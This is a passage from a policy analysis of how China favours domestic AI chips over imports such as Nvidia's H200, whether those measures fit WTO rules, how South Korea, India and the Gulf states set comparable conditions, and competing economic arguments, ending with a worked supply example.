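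If officials enforce the November bar, Chinese chipmakers get the state-funded projects, while Alibaba, ByteDance and other private firms apply for H200s individually. More American licences would then take few sales from Huawei in state-funded projects. Chinese suppliers would still have to meet the reserved demand, though. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) said the effect of the new American rules would depend partly on whether domestic manufacturers had enough capacity.

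### Cheaper electricity

Chinese provinces have also made domestic chips cheaper to run. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased subsidies that cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres using domestic chips. Data centres running foreign chips did not qualify. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly complained about the cost of using Chinese chips, which needed 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work.

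At those figures, a discount of 23 to 33 per cent would cancel the extra electricity cost. The full 50 per cent discount would leave a data centre with a power bill 25 to 35 per cent lower than if it had used the H20. However, the discount would not reduce the cost of rewriting software for a new chip, and electricity is a small cost for an AI data centre compared with the chips. The discount is therefore more likely to influence a firm that was already close to choosing a domestic chip.

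### Government purchasing

China's procurement law has required government bodies to buy domestic goods since 2003, but for two decades no general standard defined which goods were domestic. The General Office of the State Council (2025), the secretariat of China's cabinet, set one in a notice dated 28 September 2025 and effective from 1 January 2026. The notice applies to goods bought by government bodies and other public institutions. When domestic and foreign products compete for a contract, the buyer deducts 20 per cent from the domestic product's price before comparing bids, so a domestic product can cost up to 25 per cent more than a foreign one and still win on price.

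To count as domestic, a product must be transformed in China, by manufacturing, processing or assembly, into something with a new name and use. Repackaging or relabelling is not enough. The finance ministry will also set a minimum share of Chinese components for each type of product. It has five years to do so, and each requirement will then have a transition period of three to five years. Until the requirements take effect, transformation in China is sufficient, so a server assembled there around an imported H200 would probably count as domestic. An imported H200 sold on its own would not, since Shanghai's finance bureau and economy and informatisation commission (2026) excluded all imports in their local version of the rule.

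The advantage for Chinese AI chips is therefore small for now. It could become much larger once the component shares apply, because the cost of foreign chips in a server will then count against the server. The shares may not apply until the 2030s.

Enforcement relies on suppliers' signed declarations that their products are domestic, and buyers may not demand further proof. In *Opinions on Implementing the Domestic Product Notice* (2025), the finance and industry ministries told buyers to check that declarations were complete and accurate, and let local finance departments bring in accounting firms to investigate complaints. They also told officials to treat foreign-owned companies equally and to act against buyers who specify a brand or a supplier's nationality. A foreign company that manufactures in China can get the same 20 per cent deduction as a Chinese one.

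Lists of approved products restrict buyers much more directly. They are part of Xinchuang, a programme to replace foreign information technology in the Chinese public sector. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the industry ministry had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to a Xinchuang procurement list. The ministry did this before Washington approved the H200 on 8 December, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List*. The list went to ministries, state-owned companies and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*.

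The government made part of this system public in May 2026. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) reported that two state evaluation centres had published security results for AI chips for the first time. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* noted that the nine approved chips include Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910 and two from Alibaba, but none from Cambricon. So a company on the ministry's reported list in December could be missing from the public results five months later.

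The May results bind buyers only as far as purchasing rules require. In 2023 the finance and industry ministries issued such a rule for ordinary servers. Party and government bodies at township level and above must require processors and operating systems that meet the security evaluation standard, while other public buyers may choose whether to do so. The rule covers servers' main processors, not AI chips. A similar rule for AI chips would make the May results a condition of sale rather than an endorsement.

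### How the factory equipment rule works

Chipmakers in China need state approval to build or expand a factory. Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) cited three people who said that authorities had told applicants to prove, through their procurement tenders, that at least half of the equipment would be Chinese-made. Officials usually reject applications that fall short.

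Chinese officials relax the requirement to use domestic equipment where supplies are limited, particularly for advanced production lines, which need some machines that Chinese companies cannot yet make. Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* identified lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon, as the main gap. One of Reuters' sources said officials preferred a domestic share well above half and ultimately wanted factories to use only domestic equipment.

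No official text of the rule is public, and the sources did not say which agency checks the tenders or whether it counts machines or spending. The counting method matters because lithography machines are among the most expensive in a factory. An operator could buy many cheap Chinese cleaning tools, spend most of its budget abroad and still pass a test based on the number of machines.

The 50 per cent rule gives Chinese toolmakers more opportunity to improve their machines. A toolmaker needs to see its machine in real production to find the faults, but a factory that tries an unproven tool risks ruining silicon wafers. A former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told Reuters that factories such as SMIC used to prefer American equipment and gave Chinese firms little chance. The rule now pushes them towards Chinese suppliers even where American, Japanese, South Korean or European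 tools are still on sale.

Naura's etching tools, which carve patterns into silicon, are the best evidence of the rule's effect. Naura had deployed them on 14-nanometre production lines and was testing them on a more advanced 7-nanometre line at SMIC. One source said the rule had sped up this work. But the former employee said the change began with the American restrictions of 2023, which left factories with "no choice" but to work with domestic suppliers. The rule was only months old when Reuters described it, so it probably reinforced a change that the American controls had started.

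Orders for lithography equipment grew from a very low base. State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan in total. The average order was worth about 2 million yuan (less than $300,000), while ASML's advanced machines cost tens of millions of dollars each. Most of the orders must have been for parts or simple machines.

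### Measured changes in equipment

Chinese suppliers' share of the equipment market was rising before the rule could have had much effect. Lee (2026), in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews, reported 2025 figures from Jiwei, a Chinese semiconductor research company. Domestic tools made up 35 per cent of installed tools, up from 25 per cent a year earlier, and about 23 per cent of Chinese chipmakers' equipment spending. The gains were mostly in etching, deposition (laying down thin films of material) and other supporting steps. The domestic share of the most advanced lithography remained low.

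Lee describes the 35 per cent as a share of all the tools in Chinese factories, but that is hard to believe. If a fifth of those tools had been new in 2025, about three quarters of the new ones would have had to be Chinese for the Chinese share to rise by ten points. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) can be read as referring to tools installed during the year, which is more plausible. If so, Chinese tools made up 35 per cent of machines but 23 per cent of spending, so the average Chinese tool cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. The spending figure is the better measure of how much of the market foreign suppliers have lost.

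Toolmakers' sales have grown quickly too, but the timing makes it hard to credit the rule. Naura's revenue rose 30 per cent in the first half of 2025 and its rival AMEC's rose 44 per cent, mostly or entirely before officials began applying the 50 per cent threshold. In the first half of 2026, most of China's eight main toolmakers grew by between 13.8 and 69 per cent, according to Lee. Foreign equipment was scarce worldwide by then, which would have pushed Chinese factories towards local suppliers even without the rule. Chen (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*, also credited investment in AI and new memory factories.

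Plans for new factories go further than the 2025 figures. Wang (2026) reported in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* that Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory for data storage, intends to buy up to 70 per cent of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers. That is well above the share in its existing factories. However, Li (2026) cautioned in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that the most advanced flash memory still depends on foreign tools. A factory with 70 per cent Chinese equipment may therefore be unable to operate without its foreign equipment.

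### The security ruling on Micron

On 21 May 2023, China's Cyberspace Administration announced that products from Micron, the largest American memory chipmaker, had failed a security review, and told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator published the decision but not the technical findings behind it, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the alleged flaws were.

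The ruling's effects went beyond the buyers it covered. The ban led Micron to decide in 2025 to leave the Chinese market for server chips, according to a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis. Excluding one foreign company does not necessarily help domestic ones. The ruling left South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, which also sell memory in China, free to take Micron's customers, whereas a domestic share rule reserves orders for Chinese firms.

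### Why so much of this is unwritten

Trade law gives Beijing a good reason to avoid publishing some of these rules. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must treat foreign goods no less favourably than domestic ones once they have been imported. The WTO's agreement on investment measures bans requirements that companies buy local products, including as a condition of receiving an official advantage. Its subsidies agreement bans subsidies that depend on using domestic goods instead of imports. The factory equipment rule appears to break the investment agreement, and the electricity discounts appear to break the subsidies agreement.

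In its 2001 WTO accession protocol, China also agreed not to make approval for imports or investment depend on local content, technology transfer or the existence of competing domestic suppliers. The July 2026 requirement that companies explain why a Chinese chip could not do the work of an H200 comes close to such a condition. The protocol also allows China to enforce only trade measures it has published, so unpublished window guidance breaks a separate commitment.

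A rule can violate WTO law even if it is unwritten, but a case against it is harder to prove. In 2015 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld a finding that Argentina had an unwritten policy of requiring importers to make commitments, including on local content. The complainants had gathered officials' statements and evidence from companies. Foreign toolmakers that depend on Chinese customers may be less willing to help with a similar case against China.

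No Chinese official has given trade law as the reason for leaving some rules unpublished. Another possible reason is that unwritten rules are easier to relax, as the changing H200 instructions showed. Beijing's choices about what to publish still support the legal explanation, because it published the 20 per cent price preference, which is on firm legal ground, but not the equipment rule or the data centre bar.

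The price preference is legally safer because WTO rules on equal treatment exempt goods that governments buy for their own use. A separate Government Procurement Agreement opens such contracts to foreign suppliers, but it binds only the members that sign it. China applied to join in 2007 and has not yet done so. Many governments favour domestic suppliers in their own purchasing, and Huanqiu's *The "Domestic Product Standard" for Government Procurement Is Here* (2025), a Chinese news article, reports that officials defend the preference as common practice among major economies.

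The WTO exemption for government procurement probably does not cover everything the state funds. In 2016 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against India for requiring solar power developers to use Indian-made cells. The government was buying electricity, not the cells, so it could not rely on the exemption. A Chinese ministry that buys chips for its own computers has a stronger claim to the exemption than China Mobile does when it buys chips to sell computing power to customers.

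### Would a security exception cover the rules?

Beijing could defend these as security measures. WTO rules let a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". China has some evidence for this argument, because the United States has repeatedly cut off chips and tools since 2022, and a country whose factories depend on foreign machines has a clear security interest in replacing them. The United States has also justified its own chip controls on security grounds.

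The security defence has limits. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that it could examine whether an emergency existed, and described an emergency as something like armed conflict or a severe crisis. In 2022, panels used similar reasoning to reject the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. China brought one of those cases, so to defend its chip rules on security grounds it would have to argue for a broader exception than the one it opposed.

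The table shows how well the exemption and the security defence would fit each measure. These are estimates, since no WTO panel has ruled on any of the measures.

| Measure | Published? | Main legal problem | China's likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent price preference | Yes | Little, while China is outside the procurement agreement | Government purchasing; strong |
| Bar on foreign chips in state-funded data centres | No | Equal treatment of imports | Government purchasing, where the state uses the computing itself; otherwise security |
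| Electricity discounts | Known mainly from press reports | Ban on subsidies tied to domestic goods | Security; weak |
| 50 per cent factory equipment rule | No | Ban on local content requirements | Security; weak for ordinary factories |
| Micron ruling | Yes | Equal treatment of imports | Security; stronger, because it covers only critical infrastructure |

A ruling might also have little effect. The Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can appeal and leave a dispute unresolved. China, the European Union and Japan have agreed to use a substitute appeal process among themselves, so the EU and Japan, where ASML and Tokyo Electron are based, could obtain a final decision against China. But the Netherlands and Japan restrict their own toolmakers' exports to China on security grounds, and they would gain little from a narrow reading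 of the security exception that protects those restrictions.

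## Conditions set by South Korea, India and the Gulf states

China's conditions on foreign chips may be a reaction to the American controls rather than usual practice among importers. South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are on better terms with Washington and also want large numbers of Nvidia's chips. South Korea is the closest comparison because it too has companies that design AI chips. In 2025 it tried to reserve up to half of a national computing centre for them, but dropped the idea after two tenders attracted no bidders.

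### South Korea's 50 per cent target

South Korea's initial target was much more ambitious. In December 2022 its science ministry announced that Korean AI chips would make up 23 per cent of those in the country's data centres by 2025 and 80 per cent by 2030, according to KED Global's *80% of Korea's data centers to use homegrown AI semiconductors by 2030*. The chips were to come from young firms such as FuriosaAI and Rebellions, whose products are mainly for inference.

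By early 2025 the goal was smaller and applied only to the National AI Computing Center. The government wanted a public-private company to build it outside the Seoul area, with at least one exaflop of computing power (a billion billion operations per second) by 2030. *Follow-up Measures to the National AI Capability Plan* (2025), published by South Korea's joint ministries in April, set out a domestic share that would rise in stages to "at most" 50 per cent by 2030. Elsewhere the plan gives 50 per cent as the target, and Korean newspapers later described it as a requirement, so bidders could not be sure how strictly the government would apply it.

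The ministries also considered a purchase ratio. Before the centre opened, the state planned to pay cloud companies to buy advanced foreign chips, and a note in the plan raises the possibility of requiring them to buy a certain number of Korean chips too. This is the same type of condition as the 70:30 ratio reported in China nine months later. The note gives no figure, and there is no sign that the government adopted the idea. The programme bought 13,000 advanced chips for about 1.46 trillion won ($1.1 billion) through Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, according to the OECD. The ministries' criteria for choosing chips were performance for the price, available data centre space and an early start, which all favoured Nvidia.

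The government had cut the budget of its main programme for developing domestic AI chips from 940.5 billion won to 403.1 billion. Asia Business Daily's *"Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy"* (2025) quoted Cho Sung-bae, a computer scientist at Yonsei University, as saying it was unrealistic to build a competitive data centre with Korean chips alone.

### Why nobody bid

The first tender closed on 30 May 2025 without a bid. The ministry reopened it from 2 to 13 June on the same terms, and again nobody applied. Naver, Kakao and the country's three mobile carriers had attended a briefing on the project, Asia Business Daily reported.

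The financial terms were poor for a private investor. The state would own 51 per cent of the operating company, and public and private shareholders would each put in up to 200 billion won over six years. The project could cost up to 2.5 trillion won, leaving as much as 2.1 trillion to borrow. The state-owned Korea Development Bank offered loans for up to 15 years at close to the government's borrowing rate, according to Asia Business Daily's *Beyond China DeepSeek* (2025), but could add a premium for credit risk.

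A put option made this worse by obliging the private shareholders to buy out the state's stake, with interest, if the company was wound up. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* (2025) quotes an industry insider who objected to this liability on a project with doubtful profits. Bizhankook's *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid* (2025) adds that companies feared the government would designate the operator a public institution because of its state funding.

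The chip target was a lesser complaint. The companies quoted in these reports talked about control, liability and profit, although Bizhankook reported that officials were also discussing whether to remove the target. The target probably added to the doubts about profit, since the centre would have had to repay its loans by renting out chips that few customers had used.

In September 2025, the government cut the public stake, removed the put option and abolished the 50 per cent share, leaving bidders to propose their own ways of promoting Korean chips (Asia Business Daily, *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*, 2025). It also raised the investment tax credit from 1–10 per cent to 15–25 per cent. A consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, then submitted the only bid (Yoo, *South Korea $1.4bn AI compute project set to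 make progress*, 2025). The consortium included Naver Cloud, Kakao and KT, one of the carriers that had stayed away before.

The changes to the Korean tender were made together, so it is impossible to tell how much the chip target alone deterred bidders. The market had also improved. At the groundbreaking, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that people had worried about low profits in AI data centres when the project was first announced, but that the mood had since reversed.

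A Korean company that disliked the terms could also buy Nvidia's chips itself, without needing an American licence or its own government's approval. South Korea attached its condition to public money and favourable loans, so the condition could influence only firms that wanted them. A condition on import approval, like China's, is much harder to refuse.

### The Korean centre in 2026

Construction of South Korea's National AI Computing Center began on 3 August 2026 at Haenam, in the south-west. Han (2026), in *Government and Private Sector Break Ground on National AI Computing Center*, described a 40-megawatt site with 15,000 AI chips, costing about 2.5 trillion won and due for completion in 2028. The operating company, led by its largest shareholder, Samsung SDS, plans to offer some computing power from a Samsung SDS data centre in 2027.

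The official plan is for the 15,000 chips to include both foreign and Korean ones, but nobody has decided the mix. On the day of the groundbreaking, a ministry official said the government was still reviewing the use of Korean chips with the participating companies. The original proposal was for 15,000 Nvidia B200s, but he said the centre would instead install whichever chips were most suitable at the time (Han, 2026, *National AI Computing Center Not Committed to B200*). The only remaining part of the target is a research zone where Korean designers can test prototypes. Chips that perform well there are supposed to move into the centre's commercial services.

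South Korea now relies mostly on trials and public purchases to support its chip designers. In Busan, a public data centre will have 32 H200s for training and 168 Korean chips for inference, which the city counts as an 84 per cent domestic share. The share of computing power would be lower, at 57 per cent if each Korean chip had a quarter of an H200's speed. Officials plan to run AI tools for civil servants on Korean chips and compare their cost and performance with those of foreign chips, as Han (2026) reported in *Civil Servants' AI to Run on Korean Chips Too*. Samsung SDS has begun renting out computing time on FuriosaAI's chips, according to Lee Bok-hyun (2026) of NSP News.

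Other public spending has the opposite effect. In May 2026 the government chose preferred bidders for another purchase of advanced chips, worth about 2 trillion won (Choi, 2026, in ETNews). Hyun-chul Kim, head of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association, argues that if the state supplies Nvidia chips at 5 to 10 per cent of the market price, start-ups have no reason to experiment with weaker Korean ones. Kim does not want protection alone, because he thinks chips and their software improve only through repeated use by real customers, for example in reading hospital images or detecting factory faults. If he is right, South Korea is subsidising Nvidia in the part of the market where its own chip designers most need customers.

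Park (2026), in *Korean AI Data Centres Should Use More Korean Chips*, reported a new proposal in July for a target share of domestic chips in the large data centres now planned. Samil PwC, a consultancy, puts the investment at about 550 trillion won, with a first phase of 8.4 gigawatts. That phase would have more than 200 times the capacity of the Haenam site, so even a small share would be worth far more to Korean designers than half of the national centre. But private companies such as SK, GS and Naver would build these sites, and they could resist a quota as the bidders for the national centre resisted its terms.

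### India

India has sought chips for its researchers and factories to employ its workers, but it has made little attempt to link the two. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees ($1.25 billion), pays private cloud companies to rent computing power to start-ups and universities at a discount. In late 2025 the government reported a total of about 38,000 chips, at an average price of roughly 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The chips are foreign, mostly from Nvidia, with others from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. A quota for Indian chips would have been impossible to fill, because no Indian company was selling a comparable product.

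Indian rules favour local manufacture of the servers that hold the chips. A production incentive scheme approved in May 2023, with a budget of 17,000 crore rupees, pays companies to make servers, laptops and tablets in India. Public buyers also follow a "Make in India" order, which gives preference to products with at least 50 per cent local content. Products with between 20 and 50 per cent may compete but get no preference.

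This rule is poorly suited to AI servers because most of their value is in the imported chips. If the chips accounted for 70 per cent of a server's price, its local content could not exceed 30 per cent, even if every other part and all the assembly were Indian. The order can therefore benefit Indian makers of ordinary servers while doing little for AI server assemblers. China's procurement standard is easier for assemblers to meet because it does not yet set a minimum local share.

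India came closest to requiring approval for imports in August 2023, when its trade directorate announced that importers of laptops, tablets and servers would immediately need a licence. It postponed the rule the next day. From November it ran an "import management system", in which companies registered the quantity and value of their planned imports and received authorisation online. Reuters later reported, citing American government emails, that US officials had lobbied India to change the policy. India renewed the system for 2025, but in a joint statement with the United States in February 2026 it agreed to eliminate licensing procedures that delayed or limited imports of American computing and communications goods.

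The registration system could have become a quota, but India would have needed a domestic supplier to benefit from it, as Chinese officials had in Huawei. In early 2025 the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would have its own AI processor within three to five years. Manufacturing one in India is further off. The country's first large chip factory, which Tata is building with the Taiwanese firm PSMC in Gujarat, is designed for processes of 28 nanometres and older, several generations behind those used for AI chips. An Indian designer would have to order its chips from TSMC or another foreign manufacturer.

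### Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

In the Gulf, the exporter sets most of the conditions. Saudi Arabia and the UAE need American licences for advanced AI chips, and Washington has used those licences to obtain investment and security commitments.

The UAE's main agreement dates from President Trump's visit in May 2025. According to the White House fact sheet, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to align its national security rules with American ones and prevent the diversion of American technology. This is a purchase ratio in reverse, because the importer must fund at least as much computing power in the exporting country as it builds at home.

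American companies also get much of the computing power. Reuters reported that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and the rest to American companies operating there. Licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, and required both to meet security and reporting requirements. G42 had already accepted American terms in 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under an assurance agreement backed by the US and UAE governments. The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment.

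The Gulf states do ask for some things themselves, including data centres on their own territory. The UAE is providing the land and power for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Since January 2024, Saudi government agencies have generally refused contracts to foreign companies whose regional headquarters are outside the kingdom. This rule is older than the chip deals and covers every industry, so it also applies to technology suppliers that want state customers. Humain has also formed partnerships in which the seller shares the risk. In November 2025, AMD and Cisco agreed to invest in a joint venture with Humain that aims to build up to one gigawatt of AI infrastructure by 2030.

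These terms bring offices, capital and data centres, but none of the announced agreements requires a supplier to license a chip design or buy from a local chipmaker. Neither country has an established AI chip designer that could benefit from such a requirement. An Abu Dhabi state fund owns most of GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, but it abandoned the most advanced processes in 2018.

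### What gives an importer bargaining power

The quantities in this table are plans or ceilings unless marked as installed, and they cover different periods.

| Importer | Size of demand | Main source of bargaining power | Domestic AI chip firms | What it dropped or never asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 15,000 chips in the national centre; 8.4 gigawatts of private data centres | Makes most of the world's HBM | Several, mainly in inference | Dropped the 50 per cent domestic share |
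| India | About 38,000 chips in the public programme, on offer by late 2025 | Large future market | None with a comparable product | Retreated from import licensing |
| Saudi Arabia | 35,000 GB300 equivalents licensed to Humain in November 2025 | Capital and cheap energy | None established | Never sought local chip purchases |
| UAE | Up to 500,000 chips a year under the preliminary deal | Capital, energy and a ready site | None established | Never sought local chip purchases |

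Market size does not explain the differences well. The UAE expected to receive far more chips than the Korean tender involved, yet it accepted the most demanding terms from Washington. Money and electricity help a country attract chips, but American companies can find both elsewhere, and the American government can refuse an export licence.

South Korea has the strongest position in theory, because SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the HBM that Nvidia's leading chips need. But a threat to withhold memory would hurt those two companies first. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has warned that Korea's AI ambitions may not suit their shareholders. Both companies earn more when Nvidia sells more chips, including to Korean buyers, so they have little reason to support a condition that favours FuriosaAI. China has no company in that position, since Nvidia does not depend on a Chinese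 firm for a critical part.

Trade commitments also limit South Korea more than the others. It is the only one of the four to have joined the WTO's Government Procurement Agreement, which prohibits local content conditions in the public contracts it covers. No Korean official has given this as the reason for dropping the 50 per cent share, and the agreement may not cover the centre's private-led operator. But a mandatory quota for government buyers could be challenged under it.

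China also has more reason than all four to expect to lose access to foreign chips. Korean and Indian companies could buy Nvidia's best chips in 2025, and the Gulf states were negotiating for more of them. For those governments, a domestic quota meant accepting worse computing power now to insure against a cut-off that seemed unlikely. Chinese officials had already seen Washington stop sales of the H20 at short notice. South Korea's retreat is therefore weak evidence about what Beijing would do under similar pressure from its own companies, but it suggests that a country with promising chip designers will not necessarily protect them when imports are secure.

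## Economic arguments on whether foreign chips slow a domestic industry

Much of the argument over the H200 is about whether Chinese chipmakers have spare chips that imports could displace, and how much of the market Beijing will reserve for those companies whatever Washington allows. Analysts also use different measures, with some looking at how many Chinese chips are sold and others caring more about the income from those sales or the software that developers write for the chips.

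### The case that access slows Chinese chipmakers

White House officials saw H200 sales as a way to hold Huawei back, according to *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025). They expected Chinese firms with powerful Nvidia chips to build on CUDA and put less effort into Chinese alternatives. Approved buyers' chips would stay about 18 months behind the best American ones, which officials thought was close enough to keep the buyers dependent. An Nvidia spokesman told Albergotti that export controls "only fueled America's foreign competitors".

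The main argument that foreign chips slow a domestic industry is about revenue. Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China*, an opinion piece in a technology newsletter, reconstructs this argument from Jensen Huang's public remarks, then rejects it. The argument is that if ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent cannot buy from Nvidia, they buy the best Chinese chips available. Huawei, Cambricon and SMIC then spend the income on research and new factories, make better chips and close part of the gap. If the same customers can buy from Nvidia, the Chinese companies lose the orders and the money to improve.

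The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank partly funded by corporations, made a similar case in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*. It added that switching from CUDA to Huawei's CANN causes costly delays, so developers who have switched may not want to switch back. ITIF therefore wanted Washington to allow sales while Chinese demand was strong, and opposed the 25 per cent charge on them.

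Some supporters of chip sales to China worry more about other markets. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) pointed out that Huawei already sells large numbers of phones and other devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If scarcity at home pushed Huawei to make chips nearly as good as Nvidia's, customers in those regions would have a reason to buy their whole AI system from Huawei.

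All these arguments depend on Nvidia's sales replacing sales of Chinese chips. ITIF offers a reason to think they would, which is that China has a surplus of computing capacity after a surge in data centre construction. Firms with idle computers do not need both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's. But DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, and firms were eager to buy the H200 when it went on offer. The surplus may consist of weaker chips that are of little use to the leading laboratories, in which case it would not show that an imported H200 takes a sale from Huawei.

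### The case that access only adds computing power

Opponents of the sales reply that Chinese factories cannot make enough chips for Nvidia to take much business from them. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), made the most detailed version of this case in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025. He assumed that Huawei would make one million AI chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, in line with the more optimistic forecasts, then doubled both figures to allow for error. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could add in any year before 2028 or 2029.

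Huawei is far behind Nvidia, but whether foreign chips displace Huawei's depends on how its output compares with Chinese demand. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the American think tank Institute for Progress, concludes that even Huawei's peak production would fall well short of that demand. The institute therefore expected H200 sales to add to China's computing power without replacing domestic chips. It also expected Chinese companies to keep expanding production, citing a forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first.

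Access to foreign chips might even help the domestic industry. Culpium notes that Nvidia sells software called cuLitho, which uses its chips to speed up lithography calculations, so Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips to design and make replacements for them. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another CFR fellow, expects China to learn from the chips it buys and build its own later. Culpium adds that China has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on semiconductors over 25 years, so its push for self-reliance began before it lost Nvidia's chips.

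Beijing's behaviour is hard to reconcile with this view, because if imports displaced nothing, a government that wanted to help Huawei would have little reason to turn them away. McGuire argues that the refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, or that Beijing underestimated its shortage. The record for 2026, including the terms of the July approvals, fits protection better than bargaining. Chinese officials may therefore have been protecting something other than this year's sales, such as prices, software or the confidence of companies deciding whether to build factories.

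### The case that Beijing decides

The third view is that American policy matters less than Beijing's, because Chinese officials will reserve customers for domestic chipmakers whatever Washington does. The Institute for Progress, which also makes the argument about shortages, expects Beijing to create demand for Chinese chips through procurement rules and import restrictions "regardless of US export control policy". According to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*, no H200s had shipped to the firms that Washington had cleared, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blamed Beijing's wish to protect its chip industry.

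Brookings' commentary *Ball game's over* (June 2026) compares AI chips with payment cards. In the early 2000s China refused to license Visa and Mastercard for domestic payments, although their networks were better than that of China's UnionPay. China lost a WTO case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process a domestic transaction until 2024, and Visa was still waiting for a licence in 2026. By then UnionPay had caught up. The commentary predicts that Beijing will accept weaker AI models for several years in return for strong domestic chips.

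The comparison with UnionPay supports the claim about Beijing's patience better than the claim that protection will work. UnionPay could build its network without equipment that a foreign government was withholding, whereas SMIC needs lithography machines that it cannot buy. Brookings wrote that American companies had "exactly zero market share" in Chinese AI chips, which Nvidia's later sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter disproved. Beijing let in some H200s once Chinese laboratories were short of computing power, so it does adjust its protection under pressure from customers.

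In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gives a different reason for Beijing's reluctance. He argues that Chinese firms have learned that Washington can withdraw access abruptly, so they value a weaker but dependable chip over a better one they might lose. He calls denying China chips "a speed bump" that delays the country without stopping it. If he is right, some Chinese buyers would choose domestic chips without any order from Beijing. But this caution has limits, since private firms lobbied for H200s and paid high prices for smuggled ones.

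Chinese commentators discuss the same trade-off, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's review of state media and business newspapers. Supporters of buying foreign chips said that a shortage of advanced chips was slowing the training and use of Chinese models. Opponents warned that imports would take customers from domestic chipmakers just as they needed sales and feedback, and that code written for CUDA would make a later move to CANN more expensive. Economic Daily argued that a temporary easing could not repair the distrust that Washington's reversals had caused.

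White House officials hoped for the loss of customers that opponents fear. According to Albergotti, they cited Beijing's reluctance as evidence that the policy would work. That evidence is weak because both governments could overestimate the effect. A government that cares enough about independence may also refuse imports that would take only a few sales from its industry.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, Chinese firms want 1,000,000 AI chips in a year and Chinese factories can make 300,000. All the chips are equally powerful, and buyers prefer foreign ones when they can get them. If *D* is total demand, *S* is domestic capacity and *F* is the number of imports, domestic sales are the smaller of *S* and *D* − *F*.

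| Imports | Condition | Domestic sales | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exporter refuses all licences | 300,000 | 700,000 |
| 400,000 | None | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 700,000 | 70:30 purchase ratio | 300,000 | 0 |
| 900,000 | None | 100,000 | 0 |

If buyers want 1 million chips and domestic firms can make 300,000, the first 700,000 imports only fill the gap. Each import beyond that replaces a domestic chip, so imports of 900,000 cut domestic sales to 100,000. Under a 70:30 ratio of imported to domestic chips, 300,000 domestic chips allow at most 700,000 imports, so domestic sales stay at 300,000.

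The ratio protects every domestic sale in this example only because domestic capacity equals 30 per cent of demand. If demand fell to 800,000, firms could buy 560,000 foreign chips and 240,000 domestic ones, leaving domestic capacity for 60,000 chips idle. If capacity grew to 500,000 while demand stayed at 1,000,000, the ratio would still guarantee only 300,000 domestic sales. A ratio that helps a small industry can therefore hold it back as it grows, unless officials raise the domestic share.

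The example also leaves out prices. Suppose firms would pay 80,000 yuan for a domestic chip if the only chips available were 300,000 domestic ones, but 60,000 yuan once 400,000 imports had arrived. Domestic chipmakers would still sell 300,000 chips, but their revenue would fall from 24 billion yuan to 18 billion. Access to foreign chips could therefore slow the industry even during a shortage, by reducing the money available for research and new factories. The size of this effect would depend on whether Chinese chipmakers were short of money. They get large state subsidies, and more revenue would not let them buy foreign tools that exporters refuse to sell.

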